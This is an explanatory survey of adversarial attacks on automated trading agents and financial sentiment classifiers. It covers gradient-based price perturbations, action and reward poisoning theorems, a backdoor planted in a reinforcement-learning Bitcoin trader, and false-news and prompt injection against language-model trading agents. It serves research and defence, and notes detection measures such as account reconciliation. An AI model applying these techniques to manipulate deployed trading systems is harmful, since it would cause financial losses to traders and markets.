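# Adversarial attacks on trading agents and financial sentiment models

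## How automated traders use prices and news, and what an attacker can reach

A trading agent is a program that turns market data, and sometimes text, into orders to buy, sell or hold without a person approving each one. Many trading agents contain a model trained on data, and someone who controls part of the model's input can sometimes change the agent's orders by making a small change to that input. An adversarial attack on a trading agent is a deliberate change of this kind, such as shifting a recorded price by a few cents, placing a handful of orders in the same market, hiding a clause in a headline where no human reader can see it, or publishing a false post from an ordinary account. These attacks also work against financial sentiment models, which label news as good or bad for a company and often supply one of the signals an agent trades on.

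Most early research on adversarial attacks concerned images, and work on trading came later. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, cite a review of about 7,000 papers from 2013 to 2023 in which only six examined trading systems under adversarial manipulation. They also searched some 25,000 papers, up to September 2025, and found no study that traced manipulated news through a language model to a trading loss. Such attacks are now a practical concern because brokers such as Robinhood let customers connect language-model agents to their accounts, as Wang and Saxena (2026) report in *Fake News, Real Crashes*.

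### One decision by a reinforcement-learning trader

Exchanges commonly match buyers and sellers through a limit order book, which lists the price and quantity of each unfilled buy and sell order for an asset. Traders call the buy orders bids and the sell orders asks. Suppose the highest bid for a share is $100.28 and the lowest ask is $100.30. A trader who wants to buy immediately pays $100.30, and if the order exceeds the quantity offered at that price, the rest fills at the next lowest ask. Anyone's orders can therefore move the displayed prices, whatever the reason for placing them.

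Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, usually on a replay or a simulation of such a market. At each step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and then gets a reward, a number that scores the outcome. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps the observation to the action. The standard mathematical model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $R$ and the probabilities $P$ of moving from one state to the next. The agent starts without knowing $P$ and has to learn from experience which actions earn high rewards.

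Faghan, Piazza and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Algorithmic Trading Policies*, describe a simple automated trader. Its inputs are the highest, lowest and closing prices relative to the opening price for each of the last ten one-minute bars, whether it holds a share, and its current profit or loss. It can buy one share, wait, or close its position. Buying costs a commission of $C$ percent. Selling earns $100 \times (\text{sale price} - \text{purchase price})/\text{purchase price}$, less $C$.

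Put invented numbers into that set-up. A minute opens at 100.00 dollars, peaks at 100.40, dips to 99.90 and closes at 100.30, so the newest bar in the observation reads 0.004, −0.001, 0.003. The network puts a value of 0.12 on buying and 0.10 on waiting, and the agent buys at 100.30. With a commission of 0.1 percent its immediate reward is −0.1. Ten minutes later it sells at 101.30, a gain of 0.997 percent, and collects 0.897 after commission. Training does not maximise either number by itself but the discounted return

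$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k},$$

in which a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$ this trade is worth about $-0.1 + 0.904 \times 0.897 \approx 0.71$. The network's 0.12 was lower because it estimates an average over trades that go well and trades that go badly.

Researchers call such an estimate a Q-value: the expected discounted return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. Q-learning obtains it from the relation

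$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that approximates these values. Each estimate leans on the estimates for later states, which is why false data during training can do damage well beyond the step at which they arrive.

Other traders differ mainly in what they observe and how their reward is calculated. In *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents* (2023), Ataiefard and Hemmati feed their agents 45 numbers per step: cash, shares held, the ten best bids and ten best asks with their quantities, and three technical indicators. The relative strength index (RSI) measures recent momentum and is used to flag a share as overbought or oversold, the commodity channel index (CCI) is used to detect cycles, and moving average convergence divergence (MACD) compares two moving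 averages of the price. In their two published designs, the reward is the change in the portfolio's value. Some traders instead use the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns.

Software computes indicators from prices, so an attacker who alters the price record before that computation also alters the indicators. Because the indicators and the ten-bar window both cover many past steps, one false price can stay in the observation for several decisions.

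Many automated traders use a learned model only to forecast and fixed rules to trade. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2020) divides such a system into preprocessing, an "alpha model" that predicts the market, and execution logic that turns the prediction into a transaction under risk limits. The paper's own system condenses 25 one-minute bars into 17 features and predicts whether the price will rise or fall over the next five minutes. A wrong forecast in this system loses money only if the execution rules act on it.

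### From a headline to an order

The news-driven trader that Rizvani and colleagues built follows the same division, with text as an additional input. Its price half is an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, which reads the last 50 daily bars of a share and forecasts the next day's price. The forecast change, as a fraction of today's price, is $\Delta$. In the text half a language model first decides which company in the portfolio a headline concerns. A sentiment classifier then scores the headline between −1 and 1. The system averages the day's scores for each company, averages those daily figures over seven days to get $\bar{s}$, and combines the two halves:

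$$\Sigma = w_p \Delta + w_n \bar{s}, \qquad w_p + w_n = 1.$$

The trader buys if $\Sigma$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, sells short (bets on a fall) if $\Sigma$ is below $-\tau$, and otherwise holds cash. The order goes through at the next day's opening price.

In another example with invented numbers, the price model predicts a rise of 0.4 percent, so $\Delta = 0.004$. Today's headlines average 0.8 and the six previous days averaged 0.1 each, which gives a seven-day average of $\bar{s} = 0.2$. With weights of 0.9 on price and 0.1 on news, $\Sigma = 0.0036 + 0.02 = 0.0236$, which is above the threshold of 0.02, so the trader buys. If the company-recognition step fails, today's good news counts as zero. The seven-day average drops to about 0.086 and $\Sigma$ to about 0.012, so the trader doesn't buy. If the classifier had instead scored the same headlines at −0.9, $\Sigma$ would have been just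 below zero and the trader wouldn't have bought either. The recognition failure doesn't affect the classifier's accuracy, so a test of the classifier alone would miss it.

A system that takes a plain average across news stories gives a story more weight each time another outlet repeats it. The system in *Large Language Model-Driven Small-Capitalization Trading* (2026), which combines news sentiment with macroeconomic and technical signals, condenses related coverage into a representative summary before scoring, so repetition alone carries less weight. A plain average would therefore be easier to move for an attacker who relies on volume.

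The classifier in the example is FinBERT, and much of the attack literature uses a model of that name. Older methods counted words from a financial dictionary, so they missed any meaning that depends on word order. Araci (2019), in *FinBERT*, took BERT, a general language model that learns by predicting masked words, trained it further on about 46,000 Reuters articles, and then fine-tuned it to label sentences positive, negative or neutral. The labelled examples came from the Financial PhraseBank, a set of 4,845 sentences from financial news that 16 people with a background in finance and business had labelled by their likely effect on the company's share price. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Financial Applications* (Nie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) lists three separate models called FinBERT, from 2019, 2020 and 2021. They were trained on different texts, so a result for one may not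 hold for another.

Araci's model matched the human label on 86% of all sentences and on 97% of those where the annotators all agreed. Its most common mistakes were arithmetical. For example, it marked as negative a sentence reporting that a pre-tax loss had shrunk from 2.2 million euros to 0.3 million. Any count of successful attacks on such a classifier has to account for the errors it makes without an attack. The annotators themselves agreed 98.7% of the time when separating positive from negative but only 75.2% when separating positive from neutral, so a shift from positive to neutral is weaker evidence of failure than a shift from positive to negative.

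### Language models that decide directly

A classifier outputs a number, and the trading strategy determines how to act on it. More and more designs also use a language model for this second step. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, distinguish "trader agents", which make the buy, hold or sell decision, from "alpha miners", which look for predictive signals and often supply them to a trader agent. In several recent designs, language models with roles such as analyst, researcher, manager and trader work together on a single decision.

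The agent in *Fake News, Real Crashes* is about as small as a trader agent gets, 130 lines of code around one call to GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model. Wang and Saxena write it as

$$\pi(m_d, x_d) = (\alpha_d, q_d, tp_d, sl_d).$$

On day $d$ the model receives market data $m_d$ (prices, volume and indicators) and text $x_d$ (news, social media, company fundamentals). It returns an action $\alpha_d$, a number of shares $q_d$, and two price levels, one for taking profit and one for cutting losses.

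The previous system's weighted formula caps the influence of one day's news. With a news weight of 0.1 and a seven-day average, changing one day's sentiment from 1 to −1 moves $\Sigma$ by less than 0.03, and the share of capital per trade stays fixed. The language-model agent has no fixed news weight. It receives prices and text in the same prompt, and their relative influence can change from one day to the next. The model also sets the order size, so any limit on the effect of news has to be imposed from outside the model.

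A model that follows instructions can also be attacked in a way that FinBERT cannot. A classifier like FinBERT can only label a sentence, even if the sentence contains a command, but an instruction-following model may carry out the command. In prompt injection, the attacker exploits this by placing text in the input that tries to give the model new instructions. Information injection uses only false content, placed where the agent looks for evidence. An agent that acts on an invented news item is using news as its operator instructed, and a defence that scans for injected commands will not detect the attack because there are none.

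### The smallest change that changes the output

Miot (2021), in *Adversarial trading*, takes over a plain definition from earlier work on classifiers: an adversarial sample is an input that somebody has modified very slightly in order to make a model misclassify it. Faghan and colleagues put this as an optimisation problem. For a model $f$ and an input $x$, one looks for

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) = t,$$

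where $t$ is some output other than $f(x)$. The adversarial example is $x + \delta^*$, and $\|\delta\|$ measures the size of the perturbation, commonly as the square root of the sum of the squared changes (the $L_2$ norm). An attacker who does not care which wrong output results can replace the condition with $f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)$.

The trader from the first example valued buying at 0.12 and waiting at 0.10, a gap of 0.02. Suppose the gap narrows by 0.005 for each cent taken off the recorded close and by 0.002 for each cent taken off the high or the low. An attacker who changed only the close would have to lower it by four cents to eliminate the gap. The $L_2$-smallest solution spreads the change in proportion to the sensitivities, taking about 3 cents off the close and 1.2 cents off each of the other two, for an $L_2$ size of 3.5 cents. This makes the two values equal, and anything more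 makes the agent wait. The sensitivities form the gradient, which an attacker who has the network's parameters can compute directly. A neural network is not linear, but over changes this small a linear approximation is often good enough. The full observation holds thirty such prices rather than three, so each may need to move even less.

In markets, prices may change before an attacker finishes computing a perturbation for the current minute. Nehemya and colleagues therefore look for a universal perturbation, a single vector $v$ prepared on past data that pushes as many inputs as possible towards a chosen output $y$, so that $f(x+v) = y$, while $\|v\|_2$ stays below a limit. Nobody knows at the time of the attack which way the price will move. The models of Nehemya and colleagues predicted the direction correctly in roughly two cases out of three, so forcing a different forecast will sometimes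 turn a mistake into a correct call. Studies that report only changed decisions or only losses therefore do not establish the other.

There is no obvious way to measure the distance between two headlines, so what counts as a "small" change to text is a matter of choice. Rizvani and colleagues require that a human reader notice nothing. Information injection drops this requirement, since the attacker adds a whole visible item to the feed. Wang and Saxena count a success whenever the agent's action or quantity differs from its decision without the item. The added item is an adversarial input in the wider sense, but not the solution to a minimisation problem.

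### Knowledge, entry, timing and goal

A threat model states what an attack assumes about the attacker. Papers usually emphasize how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters or can compute its gradients. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the victim's inputs and chosen actions. A black-box attacker knows nothing about the model's internals but may be able to query it. Keeping the parameters secret protects a model less than it may seem to, because perturbations built on one model often transfer, meaning they also succeed against another. Faghan and colleagues point out that an attacker who watches enough of an agent's decisions can train an imitation of the agent and use it to compute perturbations.

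Faghan and colleagues mapped the points where false data can enter a reinforcement-learning trader in operation. Input channels carry data from the exchange, market indicators and social-media indicators. Preprocessing turns these data into the state, which reaches the agent over an observation channel. Orders leave through an actuator channel, and rewards return through a channel that includes bank accounts and portfolios. A man-in-the-middle attacker on the observation channel can replace a true observation with a perturbed one. The attacker can also delay observations so that the agent acts on the previous minute's prices, which requires no knowledge of the model. As evidence that interception is plausible, the paper cites an industry study, now several years old, in which 64% of the trading applications reviewed used unencrypted channels for authentication and trading data. The reward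 channel is harder to reach from outside.

Nehemya and colleagues also consider the broker, who relays market data to customers. An intruder on one customer's connection deceives only that trader, while a dishonest or compromised broker deceives every trader who uses the feed.

An attacker can write into two of the input channels on the map without intercepting anything, because those channels carry public activity. The attacker can place orders in the same market, which changes the order book that the victim observes, as in Miot's simulated book, or can post on social media or alter a headline at its source. An attacker with access to the actuator channel can change an agent's order between decision and execution without needing to fool the model. If the agent is still learning, it will then learn from an action it did not choose. The literature calls this action poisoning. *Challenges and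 Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ilahi, Usama and colleagues, 2020) is organised around four vulnerable components: state, action, reward and model. This scheme accommodates attacks on actions as well as on observations.

An attack on a trained agent affects it while it sees the false data or holds bad positions it took because of them, but an attack during training can keep affecting the agent after the attacker loses access. Faghan and colleagues summarise work by Behzadan and Munir in which agents that saw perturbed observations at least half the time during training could not, under certain conditions, recover their performance even on clean data.

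An attacker may want to cause any error at all or one particular action, which is normally harder. The attacker may also have a financial goal. Rizvani and colleagues assume an attacker who wants the victim to earn less. *Fake News, Real Crashes* assumes one who is satisfied with any flip, reasoning that someone who foresees a trade can take a position ahead of it.

### What the labels leave out

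The terms white box, gray box and black box describe only what an attacker knows about the model, and authors use them differently. The comparison below gives each attacker's label along with what the attacker can see, what they can change and what that requires.

| Study | Label | Sees | Changes | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faghan and colleagues | White box | Architecture and parameters | The agent's observations | A position on the data channel |
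| Nehemya and colleagues | White box, then black box | The market stream; in the white-box case also the model | Prices on their way to the trader | Control of a feed or a broker |
| Ataiefard and Hemmati | Gray box | Market state, victim's inputs and outputs | The order book, by trading | Money for the orders |
| Rizvani and colleagues | No direct access | That the system trades on headlines, and one share it trades | That share's headlines on one day | Write access at the source or in transit |
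| Wang and Saxena | Black box | Nothing of the prompt, model or weights | One or more public channels | An account that can post |

Attackers described as "black box" can have very different levels of access. The attacker in the study by Nehemya and colleagues does not know the victim's model but can rewrite its price data in real time, which requires a break-in or a corrupt broker. The attacker in *Fake News, Real Crashes* also does not know the model, and can only post content. The first attacker's success rate is therefore a poor guide to what the second could achieve, even against the same trader.

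The term "gray box" needs the same care. Ataiefard and Hemmati describe their attack as trading in the same market "with no extra access to the trading agent", and the adversary does not tamper with the victim's data feed. During training, however, it receives the victim's inputs, its chosen action and the profit from that action. The adversary's reward also contains the term $|\pi(a|S) - \pi(\hat{a}|\hat{S})|$, which compares the victim's policy $\pi$ before and after the adversary's order. They justify the access to actions by noting that many platforms make trades public. But a public trade does not reveal how close the agent came to a different choice, and many exchanges publish orders without the trader's name. The assumption is reasonable for someone who owns a copy of the agent and wants to test it, but an outsider would first have to build a good imitation.

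The attacker's cost is the detail that papers most often leave implicit. Ataiefard and Hemmati give their adversary a fixed budget and track its assets, because every order it places can lose money. Someone who breaks into a data feed or writes a false post risks detection but puts no capital at risk in the market.

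## Theorems on attacks that change a learning agent's actions

In action poisoning, the attacker replaces the action a learning agent has chosen, and the environment returns the reward and next state for the substitute. The agent attributes both to the action it chose. Liu and Lai (2021) proved in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* that such substitutions can teach many learning agents a policy of the attacker's choosing, and that the share of steps the attacker must change shrinks towards zero as training goes on.

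Their agent trains for $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, $T = KH$ steps in all. The attacker has a target policy $\pi^\dagger$. If the agent chooses $a_h^k$ in state $s_h^k$ at step $h$ of episode $k$, and the environment receives $\tilde a_h^k$, then

$$\text{Cost} = \sum_{k,h} \mathbb{1}(\tilde a_h^k \neq a_h^k), \qquad \text{Loss} = \sum_{k,h} \mathbb{1}(a_h^k \neq \pi^\dagger(s_h^k)).$$

Cost is the number of substitutions. Loss is the number of steps at which the agent does not choose the target action, so it measures the attacker's failures, not the trader's lost money.

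### Making a profitable trade look bad

Suppose that, in a recurring market state, a trading agent can either buy, which earns 0.3 percent on average after commission, or wait, which earns nothing. Each trade ends before the next begins. An attacker who wants the agent to wait could swap the two actions, so that the agent waits when it chooses to buy and buys when it chooses to wait. Buying then appears to earn nothing and waiting appears to earn 0.3 percent on average, so the agent learns to wait.

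Liu and Lai call this the exchange attack and point out two drawbacks. Once the agent prefers waiting, the attacker has to keep turning waits into purchases, so the number of changed actions grows in proportion to the number of steps. The account also keeps collecting the 0.3 percent, so the attack does the trader no financial harm.

If the agent can also sell short, a third action that loses 0.5 percent on average in this state, the attacker can turn each purchase into a short sale and leave waiting alone. If the agent had already bought ten times without interference, seven substitutions bring its average return for buying to $(10 \times 0.3 - 7 \times 0.5)/17 \approx -0.03$ percent, which is worse than waiting. An agent that chooses actions by their average returns then stops buying, so the attacker has few purchases left to change.

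The attack needs an action worse than the target to use as a substitute. Liu and Lai therefore assume that the target action is never the worst one available in any state, if the agent follows the target policy afterwards. If every state offered only two actions, only the optimal policy would meet this condition, so the attack could not steer a trader that can only buy or wait into a losing policy.

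### An attacker who knows the environment

The white-box method, the $\alpha$-portion attack, requires full knowledge of the rewards and transition probabilities. The attacker never touches a target action. When the agent chooses anything else, the attacker substitutes the worst action with probability $\alpha$ and the target action with probability $1-\alpha$. Write $V^\dagger$ for the value of following the target policy and $Q^\dagger(s,a)$ for the value of taking action $a$ once and following it afterwards. To the agent, every non-target action then appears to be worth

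$$(1-\alpha)V^\dagger(s) + \alpha \min_a Q^\dagger(s,a) = V^\dagger(s) - \alpha\left[V^\dagger(s) - \min_a Q^\dagger(s,a)\right].$$

Let $\Delta_{min}$ be the smallest value of the bracket over all states and steps. Each departure from the target policy seems to cost the agent at least $\alpha\Delta_{min}$. Regret is the total reward an agent forgoes compared with the best policy, here the policy that looks best under attack. If $\mathcal{R}(T)$ is an upper limit on expected regret, the agent cannot depart from the target very often:

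$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Cost}] \le \mathbb{E}[\text{Loss}] \le \frac{\mathcal{R}(T)}{\alpha\Delta_{min}}.$$

In the example, $\Delta_{min}$ is 0.5. If the agent's total regret never exceeds 20 percentage points, it makes at most 40 non-target choices on average when the attacker has $\alpha = 1$, and at most 400 when $\alpha = 0.1$. The theorem covers any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than $T$. A more efficient learner has a lower $\mathcal{R}(T)$, so the attacker needs fewer substitutions to mislead it.

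### An attacker who has to learn

In the black-box method, LCB-H, the attacker knows neither the environment nor the agent's algorithm and sees only states, chosen actions and rewards, so it has to find the worst action during the attack. When the agent chooses a non-target action, LCB-H replaces it with the suspected worst action with probability $1/H$ and with the target action otherwise.

To rate a substitute action, the attacker must estimate what the agent would earn by taking it once and then following the target policy. Some recorded episodes contain further bad substitutions, so the attacker corrects for them with importance sampling, which weights the later rewards. A later step has weight 1 if the agent chose the target action itself, $H/(H-1)$ if the attacker inserted the target action, and 0 if the attacker inserted a suspected worst action. The attacker multiplies these weights,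 so episodes with further bad substitutions drop out and the others count for slightly more. With ten steps, the product never exceeds $(10/9)^9 \approx 2.6$. If the attacker inserted bad actions half the time, the product could reach $2^9 = 512$, and a few episodes would dominate the estimate.

An estimate from a handful of trials may still be far off. The attacker therefore compares lower confidence bounds, which subtract a margin from each estimate:

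$$L_h(s,a) = \hat Q_h^\dagger(s,a) - \left(e(H-h)+1\right)\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2SAT/p)}{N_h(s,a)}}.$$

Here $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $N_h(s,a)$ is the number of times the environment has received action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, and $p$ sets the tolerated probability of error. The attacker inserts the action with the lowest bound. Untried actions have very low bounds, so the attacker tests them early. As trials accumulate, the margins narrow, and the worst action tends to keep the lowest bound.

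Liu and Lai prove that, with probability at least $1-4p$,

$$\text{Cost} \le \text{Loss} \le \frac{H}{\Delta_{min}}\,B + \frac{307\,SAH^4}{\Delta_{min}^2}\,\log\frac{2SAT}{p},$$

where $B$ is the regret limit $\mathcal{R}(T)$ plus an allowance for chance, $2H^2\sqrt{\mathcal{R}(T)\log(1/p)}$. The second term of the bound is the price of searching for the worst action. In this theorem $\mathcal{R}(T)$ must limit the dynamic regret, which compares the agent in each episode with the best policy for that episode, because the attacker's changing substitutes make the environment appear to shift. That is a stronger demand on the learner. For one named algorithm, a form of Q-learning with an exploration bonus called UCB-H, Liu and Lai prove directly that cost and loss grow only with the logarithm of $T$.

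They tested the attacks on three learning algorithms in a ring of ten positions with five possible moves, over a billion ten-step episodes. The number of substitutions and the loss grew logarithmically, and LCB-H did nearly as well as the white-box attack. The proved limit is far weaker than this result. Mean rewards in the test lay between 0.2 and 0.8, so the gap at an episode's last step, and therefore $\Delta_{min}$, could not exceed 0.6. The limit's search term alone therefore exceeds 12 billion substitutions, in a run of only 10 billion steps. The theorem establishes how the number of substitutions grows in the long run, but only the simulation suggests that it might be manageable.

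### Continuous states and actions

A trader that chooses what fraction of its capital to invest has infinitely many actions, so an attacker cannot try each one. *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to this case. The attacker accepts any action within a set distance of the target and uses a binary tree to search for bad substitutes for other actions. Each node represents a range of actions, which its two children divide. The attacker follows the branches with the lower confidence bounds to a leaf and substitutes that leaf's representative action. It splits the leaf once the statistical uncertainty is no larger than the uncertainty due to the width of the range.

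The attacker also divides the states into $M$ cells. The cost is then of order

$$\mathcal{R}(T) + MH^3K^E\log(MT), \qquad 0 < E < 1.$$

The experiments attacked three standard deep-learning algorithms, DDPG, PPO and TD3, in three environments: a slider on a rail, a vehicle on a plane, and a five-dimensional version of the vehicle task. After 400,000 training steps under the black-box attack, the PPO agent on the slider chose an acceptable action in 99.5% of the states that the target policy visits. The attack's success depended heavily on the algorithm. After 800,000 steps on the plane, TD3 chose an acceptable action in 98.6% of those states, but DDPG did so in only 70.7%, slightly less than 100,000 steps earlier.

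These tasks have few dimensions, so the slider needed only 16 cells and the plane 81. Ataiefard and Hemmati's traders observe 45 numbers, and even cutting each range in half would produce about 35 trillion cells. Because the bound on the attacker's search grows in proportion to the number of cells, $M$, it gives no useful limit for such a trader unless the attacker can compress the trader's observations.

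### Changing the reward instead

*Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker that changes the agent's rewards but not its actions. The paper's black-box attack, U2, targets $L$ learners that train one after another in the same environment. For the early learners, the attacker replaces every reward with a fair coin flip between 0 and 1. No policy is then much better than another, so a learner that reliably finds good policies has to try every action in every state, and the attacker records what happens. Once the attacker has enough data, it lowers the remaining learners' reward for each non-target action by enough to make the target policy best in every environment consistent with the data.

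The attacker's cost in U2 combines the size of each reward change with a penalty for each non-target choice. The exploration part of the average cost shrinks roughly as $(\log L)/L$, and the rest approaches the cost of the best white-box attack. An attacker facing a single trader has no early learners to explore on, so it would need to get enough observations elsewhere.

Reward poisoning can make an agent learn even the worst policy, because the attacker isn't limited to outcomes the environment can produce. In the two-action example, subtracting 0.4 from the reward for each purchase turns 0.3 into −0.1 without a short sale. But U2's guarantee also assumes that an agent visits every state with positive probability under any policy. A trader's state usually includes its holdings, and a policy of always waiting never reaches a state where it holds a share.

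Experiments on deep networks provide evidence of the general threat. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports large drops in performance in most of its tests, which used simulated control tasks. The attacker did not know the learning algorithm and could alter the rewards only within limits. In *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (2024), the attacker can alter both the reward and the next state before they reach the agent.

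### Orders between an agent and an exchange

Liu and Lai name finance among the applications of reinforcement learning but do not test a trading agent. To replace a live trading agent's orders, an attacker would have to control the actuator channel described earlier: the execution software, the machine it runs on, the connection to the broker, or the broker itself. Someone with that access could steal from the account more directly. Corrupting what the agent learns would mainly appeal to an attacker who expects to lose access and wants the damage to last, or who plans to trade against the corrupted policy.

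Account reconciliation would probably expose the attack. A firm that compares the orders its agent chose with the trades, positions and cash its broker reports would find a short position where the agent had bought. One such mismatch is enough, however rare the substitutions are, so a low cost in the theorems' sense does not make the attack hard to detect. If the attacker changed a purchase to a wait instead, the firm might mistake it for an order that never filled. The attacker could also falsify the broker's reports, but the theorems don't cover this observation poisoning because they assume the agent receives the true next state. Reconciliation could also correct what the agent learns if the training software credited each reward to the trade that actually took place.

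Markets fit the other assumptions poorly. Liu and Lai's proofs need a finite set of states, repeated episodes and transition probabilities that stay the same from one episode to the next. Market conditions change, which would also make the attacker's estimates out of date. Most trading agents in research use deep networks, which generally have no proven bound on regret, and if regret grows in proportion to $T$, so does the bound on the attacker's cost. Trading advantages are also small compared with the noise in returns. The search term contains $1/\Delta_{min}^2$, so a gap one tenth as large makes the term a hundred times larger. An attack may still work where no theorem guarantees it.

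### Attacks during a trader's training

No published experiment appears to have tested the theory of action poisoning on trading, which would mean replacing an agent's orders while it learns. *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack* has no trading task, and *TradeTrap* (2025) falsifies the stored position files of language-model traders, not their orders.

A related attack, the backdoor attack, has been tested on a trading agent. It trains an agent to take an action the attacker has chosen whenever a trigger appears in its observation, and to behave normally otherwise. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, planted a backdoor in a PPO agent that traded Bitcoin using daily prices and volumes from 2020 to 2024. Their attacker has access to the training computer. After each episode, the attacker adds the trigger to a few stored observations and changes the associated rewards,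 but not the actions. The trigger was an extra yes-or-no input, and the chosen action was to bet the whole account on a fall in Bitcoin's price.

The agent chose to short Bitcoin 100% of the time when the trigger was present, averaged over three training runs. Without the trigger, it earned as much on average as an unpoisoned agent, though returns varied widely between runs. The attacker could alter at most one observation in 20,000. These figures come from the best of several settings. In another setting, the average success rate was 66.7% with a standard deviation of 57.7, which is consistent with two complete successes and one complete failure. An attacker would also have to switch on the trigger after deployment, and an ordinary price feed has no such input. The researchers measured how often the agent took the short position but did not report how much money it lost by doing so. They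 suggest that the agent could correct its position the next day, which would limit the loss to one day's price change.

Large false rewards can expose this kind of attack. In *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024) found that SleeperNets and an earlier attack produced rewards between −5 and +6 in an Atari game whose true range is 0 to 1, so a simple range check would catch them. A day's trading return has no comparable fixed range, so a trading agent's operator would have to set limits from past data. The researchers also prove that when rewards must stay in range, forcing the agent to take the chosen action during training can fail, because the agent tries the action more often but still learns its true value. Their own attack finds actions that earned high returns and rewrites them in the stored records as the chosen action.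 As in action poisoning, the agent wrongly credits the chosen action with those returns, but this attack doesn't change what happened in the environment. It reached 100% success on several tasks, none of which involved trading.

A trading agent that learns from a simulator or replayed prices has no broker's statement to check its records against. Its developer may have obtained the simulator from someone else, as Rathbun, Amato and Oprea did with their Bitcoin environment. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) describes a backdoor that a malicious simulator developer can plant by subtly altering the simulator's mechanics, without seeing or changing any rewards, so a check on the range of rewards would not detect it. The attack worked in Atari games and in MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robotics.

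## Experiments that alter recorded prices and order books

An attacker who can falsify the inputs to a trained trading model can change its forecasts and orders. Most experiments on this kind of attack replay recorded market data, alter some of the numbers and compare the model's output with and without the change. The best-known ones, from 2020 and 2021, used small networks. Nearly all of them compute the change from a model's gradient.

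### Turning a buy into a sell

The gradient gives the strength and direction of a model's response to each input. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which comes from research on image classifiers, uses only the direction. It moves every input by the same amount $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever increases the model's error:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\right).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which measures how far the output $f(x)$ is from the correct label $y$. To force a particular wrong label, the attacker replaces $y$ with that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

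A hypothetical trader reads the last six one-minute closing prices of a share. It subtracts the sum of the first three from the sum of the last three and multiplies the difference by 10. It buys if this score is above 1, sells if it is below −1, and otherwise waits. If the closes are 100.00, 100.02, 100.01, 100.05, 100.04 and 100.06 dollars, the score is $10 \times (300.15 - 300.03) = 1.2$ and the trader buys.

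The gradient of the score is −10 for each of the three older prices and 10 for each of the three newer ones, so the attacker lowers the score by raising the older prices and lowering the newer ones. With $\epsilon$ at four cents, the trader receives 100.04, 100.06, 100.05, 100.01, 100.00 and 100.02. The score is now −1.2 and the trader sells, although each price has moved by only about 0.04 percent.

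Such small changes are enough because they all push the score in the same direction. Each lowers it by 0.4, for a total of 2.4. If a coin flip decided the direction of each four-cent change, the trader would sell only when all six flips favored the attacker, which happens one time in 64. When $n$ inputs matter equally, aligned changes move the score in proportion to $n$, while random changes typically move it in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. A model with 100 inputs can therefore withstand random noise but fail under a computed perturbation of the same size.

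The example assumes the attacker can alter all six prices. If the trader stores prices as they arrive, it already has the older five, so the attacker could change only the newest and would have to lower it by 23 cents. Three minutes later, that false price would be one of the older ones, where a low value raises the score and favours buying.

A neural network's gradient changes as its inputs change, so an attack that takes a single large step can fail. Iterative methods take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. The Carlini and Wagner (C&W) method searches for the smallest change that succeeds, which takes more computation.

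### Attacks without the victim's gradient

An attacker who cannot see the victim model's parameters can compute a perturbation on a substitute model and rely on it also working against the victim. The substitute can be trained to imitate the victim, as in an attack included in another version of the paper by Faghan and colleagues. Because market prices are public, the attacker can also train a forecaster on the same shares without observing the victim's behavior.

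The attack can still work when the substitute is a poor copy. Suppose the attacker's model of the six-price trader has weights of −4, −13, −7, 6, 15 and 9. These weights are all wrong, but their signs are right, and FGSM uses only the signs, so it produces exactly the same perturbation as it would with the trader's true weights. If one sign were wrong, one price change would work against the other five, and the attack would lower the score by 1.6 instead of 2.4. The trader would then wait instead of selling, and the attacker would have to change each price by six cents to make it sell.

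An attack's transfer from one model to another depends on whether their outputs shift in similar directions when the inputs change. They often do when both models learn from the same data with the same preprocessing, but may not when the victim model uses different indicators or forecasts over a different period.

### Perturbed and delayed observations

Faghan and colleagues attacked two deep Q-networks with full knowledge of both. One was the basic one-share trader described earlier, which traded on one-minute Russian stock prices from 2015 and 2016. The other was built with TensorTrade, an open-source framework that some people also use for live trading. This second agent started with 10,000 dollars and ten bitcoin and observed hourly data from 2020. It could wait, or buy or sell with a chosen size, stop-loss and profit target, which gave it 181 possible actions.

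The attacker could alter only the newest entry in the agent's window. False entries for the basic trader also had to form a possible price bar, with the close between the high and the low. If a false entry changed the agent's action, it stayed in the window for later decisions.

When the attacker tried at every step, FGSM changed the basic trader's action in 66% of 31,779 attempts and C&W in 41%. When the attacker tried at about one step in a hundred, FGSM succeeded in 280 of 286 attempts (98%). In one successful case, FGSM moved a bar's high, low and close by 0.02% to 0.03% of the opening price, or 2 to 3 cents on a $100 share. Some of the C&W changes were much larger. One reduced a one-minute rise from 0.7% to 0.02%, so the bar still looked possible but no longer resembled the original.

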